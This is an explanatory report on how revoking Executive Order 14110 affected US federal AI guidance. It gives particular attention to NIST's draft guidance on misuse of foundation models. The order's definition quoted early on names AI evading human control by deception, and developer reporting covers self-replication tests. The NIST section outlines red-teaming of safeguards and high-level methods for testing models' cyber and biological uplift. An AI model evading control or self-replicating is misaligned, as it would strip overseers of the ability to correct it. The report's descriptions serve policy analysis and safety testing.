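# What Happened to US Federal AI Risk Guidance After Executive Order 14110 Was Revoked

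## The 2023 order and the risk documents it commissioned

Executive Order 14110, a presidential directive on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and secure, was the main US federal policy on the risks of advanced AI from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed it, until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it. Federal agencies wrote risk assessments, guidance and rules under the order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, replaced its rules on agencies' own use of AI in April 2025, according to *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, had finished a guide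 to the risks of generative AI before the revocation, but its guidance on the misuse of the most capable models was still a draft.

### How the order assigned work

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, based on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing statutes. Congress does not vote on executive orders, so a later president can revoke one without its approval. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, said in its report on the revocation that such orders tend to be short-lived.

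An executive order binds agencies, but it can bind private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defense, to require AI developers to report to the government, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for planned rules on cloud providers. The order did not bind independent regulatory agencies. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) only encourages them to take part, for instance by contributing to risk assessments of critical infrastructure.

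Kerry (2024), in *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered*, called Executive Order 14110 the longest executive order in history, at 110 pages. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) divided it into 150 requirements, with more than 50 federal bodies leading at least one. The Executive Office of the President led 25 and the Department of Commerce led 24, according to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023).

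A typical task in the order had a responsible official, a required product, a list of officials to consult and a deadline counted in days from signing. Section 4.4(a)(i), for example, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The secretary had to consult the Secretary of Energy and the White House science office, and send the president a report with recommendations for overseeing the models concerned.

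Some deadlines depended on when an earlier task was finished. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of labeling and detecting AI-generated content, then 180 days to turn the report into guidance. OMB then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If each office used its full time, the last step was due 600 days after signing, in June 2025, but the order was revoked on day 448. Within weeks of the signing, Stanford researchers had suggested that the short deadlines might reflect a push to finish before a new president could revoke the order. In section 4, on safety and security, 90 percent of the requirements had deadlines, compared with 72 percent in the order as a whole.

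Much of section 4 concerns what the order calls a "dual-use foundation model". AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an archive copy of the text, defines this as a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses across many contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition lists three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if users receive it with technical safeguards in place.

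### The risk documents on the day of revocation

Seven products matter most to anyone assessing the risks of advanced AI.

| Product | Section | Responsible body | Date | Status on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models | 4.1(a)(ii) | NIST | First draft July 2024, second draft January 2025 | Public draft |
| Generative AI profile, a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | NIST | Draft 29 April 2024, final version July 2024 | Final |
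| Report on AI and CBRN threats | 4.4(a)(i) | Department of Homeland Security | April 2024 | Final |
| Reporting duty for developers of large models | 4.2(a) | Department of Commerce | Reports from January 2024, proposed rule September 2024 | Rule proposed but not final; company reports unpublished |
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic genes | 4.4(b)(i) | Office of Science and Technology Policy | April 2024 | Final |
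| Rules on agencies' own use and purchase of AI (M-24-10 and M-24-18) | 10.1 | OMB | 28 March 2024 and September 2024 | Final |
| National security memorandum on AI | 4.8 | White House national security staff, for the president's signature | October 2024 | Final |

The final documents differed greatly in legal force. NIST's profile is guidance, which recommends practices without making them legally binding. OMB's memoranda bound the agencies that received them, and Kerry thought the first was perhaps the order's most consequential product. The gene-synthesis framework fell between the two. It encouraged companies that make DNA to screen their orders and customers, and section 4.4(b)(iii) of the order required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from companies that followed it.

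The order linked several of these products, so a delay in one left a gap in another. Section 4.2(a) required developers to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Red-team testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST had written the guidance, developers had to report any tests they had run on help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

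The government did not publish all of the results. Commerce did not disclose what companies had reported, and the Department of Homeland Security withheld details of agencies' risk assessments for critical infrastructure such as energy and water. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) acknowledged that security was a plausible reason in both cases. Still, outside developers and auditors cannot use unpublished assessments for comparison.

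### How much agencies had carried out

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". The number is plausible, since 108 of the 150 requirements Stanford identified had deadlines, and about 102 of those fell within the first year. The claim does not cover the other 48 or so requirements, which had later deadlines or none.

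GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) covers a small part of this. Auditors chose 13 requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. They examined agencies' documents, interviewed officials, and rated a requirement "fully implemented" only if the evidence satisfied all of it. All 13 received that rating. But all 13 came from the order's sections on managing AI in government, hiring AI specialists and coordinating the order itself. Of the products in the table, only OMB's memorandum on agencies' use of AI was among them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the guidance on dangerous models.

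Stanford's researchers marked a requirement "implemented" only if they found sufficient public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet, such as an agency announcement or independent reporting. At 90 days, the White House claimed that 21 requirements then due were complete. The researchers confirmed that 11 were complete, found eight in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that they could confirm 49 of 69 requirements, or 71 percent, at 180 days. These figures are minimums, because agencies could have completed other tasks confidentially.

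Neither count extends to the day of revocation. Stanford HAI last updated the status column of its tracker on 18 June 2024, five weeks before NIST's main deadline of 26 July, and the rows for NIST's guidance still read "in progress". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that all the 270-day actions, due by that deadline, were complete. These included NIST's misuse guidance, the document most relevant to advanced models, which counted as complete although it was still a first public draft, a version that NIST issues for comment and that does not represent its settled position. The order's wording, "coordinating or developing guidelines", allowed for this.

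Completion is also weak evidence of quality. Agencies submitted all the assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure that the order required by January 2024, but GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found that none fully did what a sound risk assessment should. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of large agencies had filed the plans or statements that OMB's memorandum required, compared with 12 percent that had published the plans due under a 2019 order. But only 14 of the 42 agencies that filed plans specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI.

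### Why outsiders want a government baseline

A baseline is a reference document against which developers, regulators or auditors compare their own risk assessments. Suppose two companies each report that their model gives no meaningful uplift to someone trying to make a pathogen, meaning it adds little to what that person could do without it. One company had novices attempt laboratory tasks for several weeks, with and without the model, while the other gave the model a multiple-choice exam. Their conclusions are the same but rest on very different evidence. If both companies work from the same baseline, an auditor can check point by point which of its practices each one followed.

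If the companies wrote such a document themselves, it would solve the problem of comparison, but they would be setting the criteria for their own assessment. The government is also better placed to cover weapons risks, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. By October 2024, the Department of Energy had built tools for testing AI models and used them to examine nuclear risks, work that a private auditor would struggle to reproduce. A government text also helps legislators, because a statute or contract can cite it and leave the technical detail to the agency that wrote it. The 2023 order did this when it tied company reports to NIST's guidance. It also directed Homeland Security to build NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then directed the White House to coordinate steps toward making suitable parts of those guidelines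 mandatory.

When all agencies use one document, they all inherit its mistakes. GAO found that Homeland Security's instructions for the infrastructure assessments did not have agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how probable one was. The agencies responsible for different sectors were working from the same instructions, so the omission could spread to all of them. This is one reason a stable baseline should still be open to correction. Another is that AI models change every few months, so a text that nobody can alter will soon be out of date.

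Five tests together capture what an outside party needs.

- *It can still be obtained.* Anyone should be able to get the full text, whether from the agency or from an archive. The Biden White House's fact sheets pass: they remain on an archive site under a notice that the material is "frozen in time". The reports that developers sent to Commerce fail, since the department never published them.
- *It keeps official standing.* The agency still treats the document as its current position. OMB's M-24-10 remains easy to find, but OMB has replaced it, so an auditor who cites it today is citing history. A public draft has not yet acquired this standing and so has none to lose.
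- *Its content is fixed by version.* A number or date identifies one exact text, so that two assessments citing it refer to the same words. A web page that an agency edits without notice fails this test even if every edit is an improvement.
- *Someone maintains it.* People with the time, money and technical knowledge revise the document as models and evidence change. Without them it can keep its official standing for years while its advice goes stale.
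- *An institution answers for it.* A named body will explain what a passage means, accept corrections and defend the text against criticism. Maintenance alone does not guarantee this. A contractor can update a document competently without having the authority to settle a dispute between a developer and an auditor over what it requires.

The tests for fixed content and for maintenance conflict. If a contract cites one dated version (a fixed reference), its meaning stays the same when the agency revises the text, but it also keeps the old version's errors. If it cites whatever version is current (a moving reference), it includes the agency's corrections but also any changes a new administration makes.

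## What revoking an executive order does to work done under it

### The revocation and the reviews

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Section 2 of that order revokes 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden presidency and lists the AI order as item (ggg), with only its number, date and title. In the opening section, Trump justifies the revocations as a whole by criticizing diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but does not mention AI.

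The list of 78 left out some of Biden's AI policy. It did not include an order on AI infrastructure that Biden signed six days before his term ended. Trump did not revoke that order until 23 July 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code. The list also omitted the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Instead, section 3(c) gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

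Trump ordered two overlapping reviews of what agencies had done under the 2023 order. The first, under section 3(b) of Executive Order 14148, required the directors of two White House offices, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, to examine every government action taken under any of the 78 items and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". The section gave no other test for deciding what to change and set no deadline for the review. Its 45-day limit applies only to a separate task, listing more presidential orders to revoke. Trump signed a second batch of revocations on 14 March 2025, published by the White House as *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

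The second review dealt only with AI. Trump ordered it on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5(a) made three officials responsible: the president's assistant for science and technology, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. The work had four steps:

1. The three officials review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under the 2023 order, consulting the agency heads they consider relevant.
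2. They identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy.
3. The heads of the agencies concerned suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. Where that takes time, agencies grant every exemption that the existing rules permit.

The new policy is a single sentence that commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The test is broad, because an action fails it if it *may be* inconsistent with that sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) shows that Biden used the same "may be" wording in January 2021, when he told agencies to review the first Trump administration's actions on science and the environment. Trump revoked that order too, as item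 (f) of the 78.

The officials had to start the review "immediately", but the order set no date for them to finish. The only firm deadline in section 5 gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI. The order also did not require the officials to publish their findings. The White House does not appear to have released a list of the actions they identified, so outsiders have to infer the results from what each agency later did.

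A third measure applied to work in progress. At the start of his second term, Trump told agencies to issue no new rules until one of his appointees had approved them. This freeze counted guidance documents as rules, according to *President Trump's Executive Orders and Memoranda* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had also extended their opening freezes to guidance.

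### Why documents outlast the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 three days before he issued Executive Order 14179, but he could not end most of the work done under the 2023 order the same way. None of the later sections of Executive Order 14179 revokes anything, although Trump wrote in its opening section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

When an agency carries out an executive order, it uses powers Congress gave it, and the result is the agency's own act. Revoking the order does not undo that act. Before an earlier change of president, the law firm Venable (2016) told clients that a president cannot use an executive order to invalidate an agency's final actions, which stay in force until the agency revokes or amends them or a court overturns them. Both of Trump's January orders contain a standard clause preserving agencies' legal authority.

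A president who wants the implementing documents withdrawn therefore has to order that separately. In 2009, Barack Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on how agencies make rules, and in the same text told OMB and the agencies to rescind the orders, rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Trump's instruction in 2025 was narrower, and told agencies to act only on documents that failed the test in section 5(a).

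Mondaq's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*, a lawyers' note for government contractors, says that when a president revokes an order but the clauses implementing it are still in signed contracts, the effect remains unclear until agencies act. In some past cases, this has taken months or years.

Revocation immediately ends any duty that existed only in the order. For example, the order's schedule for labeling AI-generated content could have given OMB until June 2025 to tell agencies how to label their own material. After 20 January, OMB no longer had to issue those instructions, though it could still have done so under its own powers.

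### What it takes to end each kind of work

The effect of revocation on a piece of work depends on the work's legal form and how far it had progressed by 20 January 2025.

A published report, such as the Department of Homeland Security's on AI and weapons threats, is the easiest kind of work to ignore because it binds nobody. It is also the hardest to undo, since there is nothing to repeal and the department cannot recall copies that other people hold. The department can only announce that the report no longer represents its view, or stop relying on it. Finished guidance is similar, except that an agency may still be applying it every day. An agency can normally rescind guidance without public consultation unless a particular statute requires it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). A new president can also immediately direct agency heads to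 withdraw discretionary guidance, according to another analysis by the service, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*.

An unfinished draft can end without any decision, because the agency only has to stop working on it. Revocation removes the order's instruction to finish, and in 2025 the agency also needed a Trump appointee's approval under the freeze. Some drafts were finished anyway. In December 2023, NIST had published a draft on differential privacy, a mathematical way of measuring how much privacy people lose when a dataset includes their information. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), came out on 6 March 2025, 45 days after the revocation, and its abstract still describes it as fulfilling an assignment from the 2023 order. This shows that an agency could complete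 the order's work after the revocation. It is weaker evidence about drafts on dangerous capabilities, since reviewers were unlikely to see advice on evaluating privacy software as an obstacle to AI dominance.

A memorandum that binds agencies stays binding until the office that issued it withdraws or replaces it. OMB's two memoranda on AI therefore still applied to agencies after 20 January, although officials had instructions to grant exemptions. OMB could replace them with little procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make rules, usually requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider public comments, but it exempts matters of agency management, personnel and contracts. OMB issued its replacements in April 2025, shortly after the 60-day deadline.

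A proposed rule has no legal force until it becomes final, and before then a new administration can stop it from being issued. The Department of Commerce's rule on reporting by AI developers, proposed in September 2024, was still not final when the order was revoked. If it had been, Commerce would normally have had to publish a proposal to repeal it, take comments, respond to them in a final rule and, in most cases, wait at least 30 days before the repeal took effect. Commerce would also have had to give what the Supreme Court calls a "reasoned analysis" for the change, addressing any earlier factual findings that weighed against it and the interests of people who had relied on the rule.

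A rule now becomes hard to withdraw before it is published. An agency sends a finished rule to the Office of the Federal Register, which puts it on public inspection, typically a business day before publication. In 2020 a federal trial court held that an agency could still withdraw a rule at the inspection stage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. In 2022 the appeals court for the District of Columbia held that withdrawing a rule from that stage onward requires notice and comment. An outgoing administration can thus protect a rule by getting it to public inspection before inauguration day. Congress can still use a fast-track procedure to strike down rules from the last months of a presidency, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without a new law.

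Whether a body survives the revocation of an executive order depends on who created it. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts, operated under a 2021 executive order. When Trump revoked that order, as item (r) of the 78, the council lost its mandate the same day. A body that a department sets up under its own authority does not depend on an executive order. The AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, outlasted the 2023 order for this reason, though under new names. But a secretary can rename, shrink or close such a body without asking the public, because the Administrative Procedure Act also exempts rules about an agency's own organization from notice and comment. Only Congress can provide firmer protection, by passing a statute that requires the body to exist or by setting aside money for it.

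Some federal AI guidance fell outside the AI review. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Executive Order 14110, so the framework was not an action taken under the order.

### Formal withdrawal and quieter endings

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) formally withdrew its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which it had issued in February 2024 "pursuant to" the 2023 order. US law allows only humans to be inventors, so examiners needed guidance on whether a person who had used AI had contributed enough to qualify.

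In 2024, the patent office took a test for people who claim to be joint inventors from a court case, *Pannu v. Iolab*, and applied it to a person working with an AI system. Under the test, each person must have contributed significantly to the invention, the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole, and it must go beyond explaining what was already well known.

USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 28 November 2025, rescinds the earlier text "in its entirety". According to the notice, the *Pannu* test determines whether several people are joint inventors, and an AI system is not a person, so a lone inventor using AI raises no question of joint invention. Examiners should instead ask whether that person formed a definite and complete idea of the invention, as they would for any other invention. The notice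 treats AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment.

Anyone who had relied on the 2024 guidance could learn from this notice which document had ended, when and why, whether all or part of it had ended, and what replaced it. The notice does not mention Executive Order 14179, Trump's AI order, but the USPTO said in an alert to subscribers that the new guidance implemented it. Guidance issued under the 2023 order had remained the office's official position for ten months after the 2023 order was revoked.

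Many documents end less formally. Recommendation 2021-7 of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, lists three ways guidance can stop reflecting an agency's position. The agency can rescind it by announcement, a later law, rule or court decision can supersede it, or it can "fall into disuse". Disuse has no specific date, and a reader may not be able to tell whether the agency has stopped using the guidance or just neglected it.

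The Biden White House's pages about the 2023 order came down from the official site when the administration changed on 20 January 2025. A missing page is weak evidence of a document's legal status, because an agency may take down a document without rescinding it. Withdrawn documents can also stay online. The Patent Office's 2024 guidance is still in the Federal Register, and a reader who finds only that document can't tell that the office withdrew it.

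Consultations can also end without a result. The Patent Office asked for comments when it issued its guidance in February 2024. In its November 2025 notice, it neither discussed any comments nor invited new ones. The office was not required to consult on guidance, but people who had sent detailed criticisms could not tell from the notice whether anyone had considered them. The consequence is more serious for a draft, which stays online indefinitely, neither adopted nor withdrawn, if the agency publishes nothing further after the comment period closes.

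The loss of staff leaves even less of a public trace. Technical guidance often depends on a few specialists, and not all of them work for the government. The differential privacy guidelines list four authors, two from NIST, one from the University of Vermont and one from the company Galois. If such a group breaks up, the text keeps its number and official status, but nobody may be left who can correct it. Ending an advisory board has a similar effect on the documents it helped to shape. When Trump revoked the science council's order on 20 January 2025, he withdrew none of the council's reports but removed the group that could have updated them.

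### The arguments over revocation

The administration makes an economic and a political argument in the opening section of Executive Order 14179. It first argues that existing AI policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and that the country needed to remove them to keep its lead. It then argues that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which implies that Biden's policies had encouraged such agendas. The order gives no example of either problem.

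The economic argument is most convincing for the parts of the 2023 order that imposed duties. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government, and OMB's memoranda added procedures that agencies had to follow before using AI. The argument is less convincing for NIST's guidance, which companies could ignore without penalty. A defender of the revocation could reply that voluntary guidance tends to become binding. Customers write it into contracts, legislators cite it in statutes, and the 2023 order itself told officials to work toward making parts of the guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory. This is a fair point about where guidance can lead, but it does not show that any particular document was already holding companies back.

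Critics can also object that Trump revoked all of the order's roughly 150 requirements on 20 January, three days before he told officials to find out which of the resulting actions caused problems. Had the review come first, he could have removed the burdensome parts and kept the instructions that served his own policy. National security is one of that policy's three stated aims, and much of the 2023 order's section on safety concerned weapons and cyberattacks. The administration could answer that a president may replace a predecessor's program without arguing over each item, and that agencies remained free to keep useful work. That is legally correct, but in practice the revocation left agencies to decide how much work to continue, with no presidential instruction or deadline for doing so.

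Revocation left finished documents largely unaffected, at least at first. Most of the guidance was voluntary both before and after 20 January, most of the order's dated tasks had fallen due in its first year, and revocation did not erase what agencies had already published. It mattered more for the reporting duty, which was mandatory, and for tasks that agencies had not completed. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a surviving text also faced uncertainty. The AI review had no end date and no published results, so a document could remain in place for months without anyone outside the government knowing whether it had passed.

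The revocation itself did little to settle what would happen to two Department of Commerce documents that came from the order. NIST finished its privacy guidelines about six weeks later and still credited the 2023 order. The Patent Office kept its inventorship guidance until November, then withdrew all of it. Both documents lost the order's backing on the same day, and neither bound companies the way a regulation does. Officials decided separately what to do with each.

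## NIST's guidance on the misuse of foundation models

NIST has published two drafts of its guidance on the misuse of advanced AI models, NIST AI 800-1, but apparently no final version. NIST's AI Safety Institute wrote them because the 2023 order told the Department of Commerce to give developers guidelines for testing such models and managing their risks. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2024) came out in July 2024. The revised draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025) followed on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order.

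NIST accepted comments on the 2025 draft until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was behind the guidance, 54 days before that deadline. NIST still had authority to finish the work because the institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which a president cannot revoke, and the national security memorandum of October 2024, which Trump did not revoke with the order. In the memorandum, Biden told the institute to issue guidance on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks.

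### How the guidance works

Both drafts deal only with misuse risk, the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause harm. These harms include weapons development, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes the ability to evade human control, but neither draft covers accidents or other harm that a model causes without anyone's malicious intent.

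The 2025 draft has seven objectives and 20 practices for meeting them. Under each practice, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave recommendations and listed records that could show whether a developer had followed the practice. Developers may use other methods if they document those methods in similar detail and explain why they work at least as well. An auditor would probably find the lists of records the most useful part.

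Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse, and the work starts before training. The developer chooses proxy models, which are models already in use that probably have similar abilities to the planned one. It studies how people have misused them and how well their safeguards have held up, then forecasts what the new model will be able to do. Next, it writes threat profiles, each covering who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how large it would be. It counts only the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond that from tools the attacker already has.

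Under Objective 2, the developer matches each worrying capability to safeguards, explains why those safeguards should be enough, and records what it will do if tests show they are not. Under Objective 3, if a stolen model would be dangerous, the developer assesses the threat from outside attackers and its own staff, limits access to the model's weights (its parameters), and may hire testers to try to break in. If its plan for managing misuse relies on keeping the model confidential, it should halt development whenever it cannot protect the model well enough.

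Objective 4 is measurement, and it has two parts. In the first, the developer tests what the model can do. The institute recommended starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. A simple test can be enough to rule out a danger, because a model that fails a task experts consider much easier than the harmful one probably cannot do the harmful one either. If the model passes, the developer has learned little and needs a more realistic test. Testers should also try to get the model's best performance, for instance by improving the prompts or giving it software tools, because attackers will do the same.

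The second part of Objective 4 covers testing the safeguards. A red team gets a defined goal, a measure of success and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team has less time or expertise than the attacker it represents, the developer can compensate by making the task easier, for example by giving the team fuller access to the model.

Objective 5 covers the decision to release. The developer estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and considers leaving a margin of safety for methods attackers discover later. If it cannot manage the risk adequately, it decides whether to change or delay the release. Under Objective 6, the developer monitors for misuse after release, plans its response to incidents, pays outsiders who report flaws and promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith. Objective 7 covers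 disclosure, mainly through regular public reports on the developer's tests, safeguards and internal decision process.

### One scenario, written down

Suppose a developer is planning a general-purpose model that writes code well. It will sell access through an API, an online interface that lets customers send requests while the model stays on the developer's servers. One threat profile might be a criminal group that uses the model to research companies it plans to extort. The table shows what the developer could record for that profile, with invented figures.

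| Objective | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify | A profit-seeking group with moderate skills spends a fifth of its working time gathering public information about targets, and the model could do this for it. This kind of extortion already costs victims $400 million a year. Estimated added harm: up to $100 million a year. |
| 2. Plan | Safeguards: training the model to refuse such requests, checks on customer accounts and automated monitoring. If tests show that these are too weak, the company will delay the release. |
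| 3. Protect | A thief could run the model without safeguards. Few employees can reach the weights, and access takes two people. Results of the latest break-in test. |
| 4. Measure | In a trial with fictitious companies, the model saved half of the research time. Revised estimate: $44 million. With safeguards on, a red team saved only a tenth of the time. Revised estimate: $8 million. |
| 5. Decide | Remaining risk of about $8 million a year, the margin of safety, and the reasons why the company accepts this. |
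| 6. Monitor | How the company detects suspicious use, who responds, and how outsiders can report a flaw. |
| 7. Disclose | A public report on methods, results and safeguards, without details that would help attackers get around them. |

The first estimate uses a calculation from the draft's appendix on cyber misuse. If a task takes up a share *s* of an attacker's time and the model does all of it, each attack takes only 1 − *s* as long as before, so the attacker can make 1/(1 − *s*) times as many. When *s* is 0.2, the attacker can make 1.25 times as many attacks, which adds a quarter to the existing $400 million of harm, or $100 million. In the trial, the model saved half of the research time, so *s* drops to 0.1 and the added harm to about $44 million. With safeguards on, *s* is 0.02 and the added harm is about $8 million.

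This calculation assumes that the group spends all the time it saves on more attacks, and that those attacks succeed as often as before. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that real effects are unlikely to be so simple. The true figure could be lower, because the next target may be harder to break into than the last, or higher, because attacks that take less time may attract more criminals. The calculation is useful to outsiders mainly because it states its assumptions openly enough to be challenged.

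The draft does not help the developer decide whether $8 million is acceptable. Two companies could record the same figure, follow every practice and make opposite decisions. An auditor could check that each company had kept the records and based its decision on them, but not that either had met a common safety standard.

### What changed between the drafts

In its 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute removed a practice that would have made these decisions easier to check. The 2024 draft had recommended that developers define a risk threshold for each threat profile, meaning a level of misuse risk they consider unacceptable, and keep a record of those thresholds. Under the 2025 draft, developers still record why a release was within their "risk tolerances", but they need not write the tolerance down in advance. In the extortion example, a company under the 2024 draft might have set its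 limit at $5 million before training and then had to explain a release at $8 million. Under the 2025 draft, it could see the test results first and then decide that $8 million was tolerable.

A reasonable argument for the change is that estimates like these are very uncertain, and a numerical limit can make them look more precise than they are. But dropping the practice altogether also removed the option for developers to state a threshold in words, for instance that the model must not let novices complete a task that now takes an expert.

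The institute softened some other wording too:

- The 2024 draft gave three options for a release that was too risky: modify, delay or cancel it. The 2025 draft gives only the first two.
- In an appendix on safeguards, the 2024 draft included the option to "not develop the model at all". The 2025 draft mentions delaying development instead, although the entry's heading still begins "Stop developing a model".
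- The 2024 draft recommended red teams of external experts who were meaningfully independent of the developer. In the 2025 draft, independence is one factor to consider among several.
- The 2024 draft recommended sharing information on risk management with independent recipients who could publicize failings. The 2025 draft recommends sharing it with other companies and organizations that work with AI models, to advance the science of safety.

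Other changes made the guidance more demanding. The 2025 draft recommends that developers compare their past risk predictions with what happened, where possible. It also recommends that they give the public, as well as employees and contractors, a formal process for raising concerns, and that their public reports cover tests done both before and after release.

**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer then can't monitor all use of the model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In the extortion example, the $8 million estimate would no longer hold, and the developer would have to use the $44 million estimate or a higher one.

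Both drafts warn that a developer has very few ways to undo the publication of a model's weights, but neither advises against publishing weights in general. The 2024 draft lists control over access to the weights as a separate safeguard and recommends that developers consider when wide release is appropriate. The 2025 draft covers publishing weights under staged release, in which a developer first offers the model through an API, learns how people use it, and publishes the weights later. It also recommends that developers of open models keep a way to learn of misuse and work with the sites that host the models.

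The 2025 draft also states explicitly that the guidance applies to marginal risk. This matters most for open models. If people can already download a similar model, publishing another adds little marginal risk. The measure can miss a large increase in total risk across a series of releases that each add little to the one before.

In 2024, the institute gave one paragraph to parties other than developers and their close partners, and noted that they were not the document's focus. The 2025 draft has a section on eight groups: cloud providers, sites that host models, companies that build products on them, app stores and similar platforms, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. It lists the most relevant objectives for each of the first six groups. A hosting site, for example, can set terms of use and report misuse. The advice is brief, and developers remain responsible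 for most of the records.

**Chemical and biological misuse.** Two new appendices, on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, take up 28 of the guidance's 58 pages before the endnotes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described three kinds of barriers that stop attackers. Technical barriers include a lack of laboratory skills, operational barriers include a lack of equipment and money, and motivational barriers include the belief that an attack would be too difficult. A developer estimates which of these barriers a model would lower, and for whom. A model that removes only the technical barriers may add little risk if the attacker still can't get the materials.

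The appendix describes four types of test. Automated benchmarks are large sets of questions with known answers or a scoring guide. In assistant tasks, testers ask the model for practical help and experts grade the result. In expert assessments, specialists question the model freely. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. The institute considered uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessments because they measure what people achieve.

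Uplift studies are also expensive. The institute recommended enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. If 20 percent of unaided novices complete a task, a developer would need about 80 people per group, by a standard calculation, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent. Few organizations could afford this if the task takes weeks in a laboratory. The institute also recommended choosing participants who match the attackers in the threat profile, testing their skills at the start instead of relying on their own descriptions, and preventing the groups from sharing information. It suggested looking closely at the best performers, because a few very capable people could be dangerous even if the average barely changes.

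Developers with fewer resources can compare their model with one that someone else has studied thoroughly. If their model does much worse on related questions than a model with known and acceptable effects, it is probably no more dangerous. By January 2025, however, simpler tests were already becoming less useful for screening. The institute noted that the best models often matched human experts on them, so passing no longer distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones.

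The appendix on cyber misuse lists three ways a model could help attackers. It could let them attempt more attacks (automation), make each attack more likely to succeed (attainment), or let more people attack (accessibility). Testing is easier than in biology because a model can attack an isolated computer network without hurting anyone. Many tests use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute cautioned that these puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software and always have a solution. They are better for comparing models with each other, or with human experts, than for estimating real danger.

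The institute suggested giving verified defenders first access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It added that organizations are often slow to install fixes and that some old systems can't receive them.

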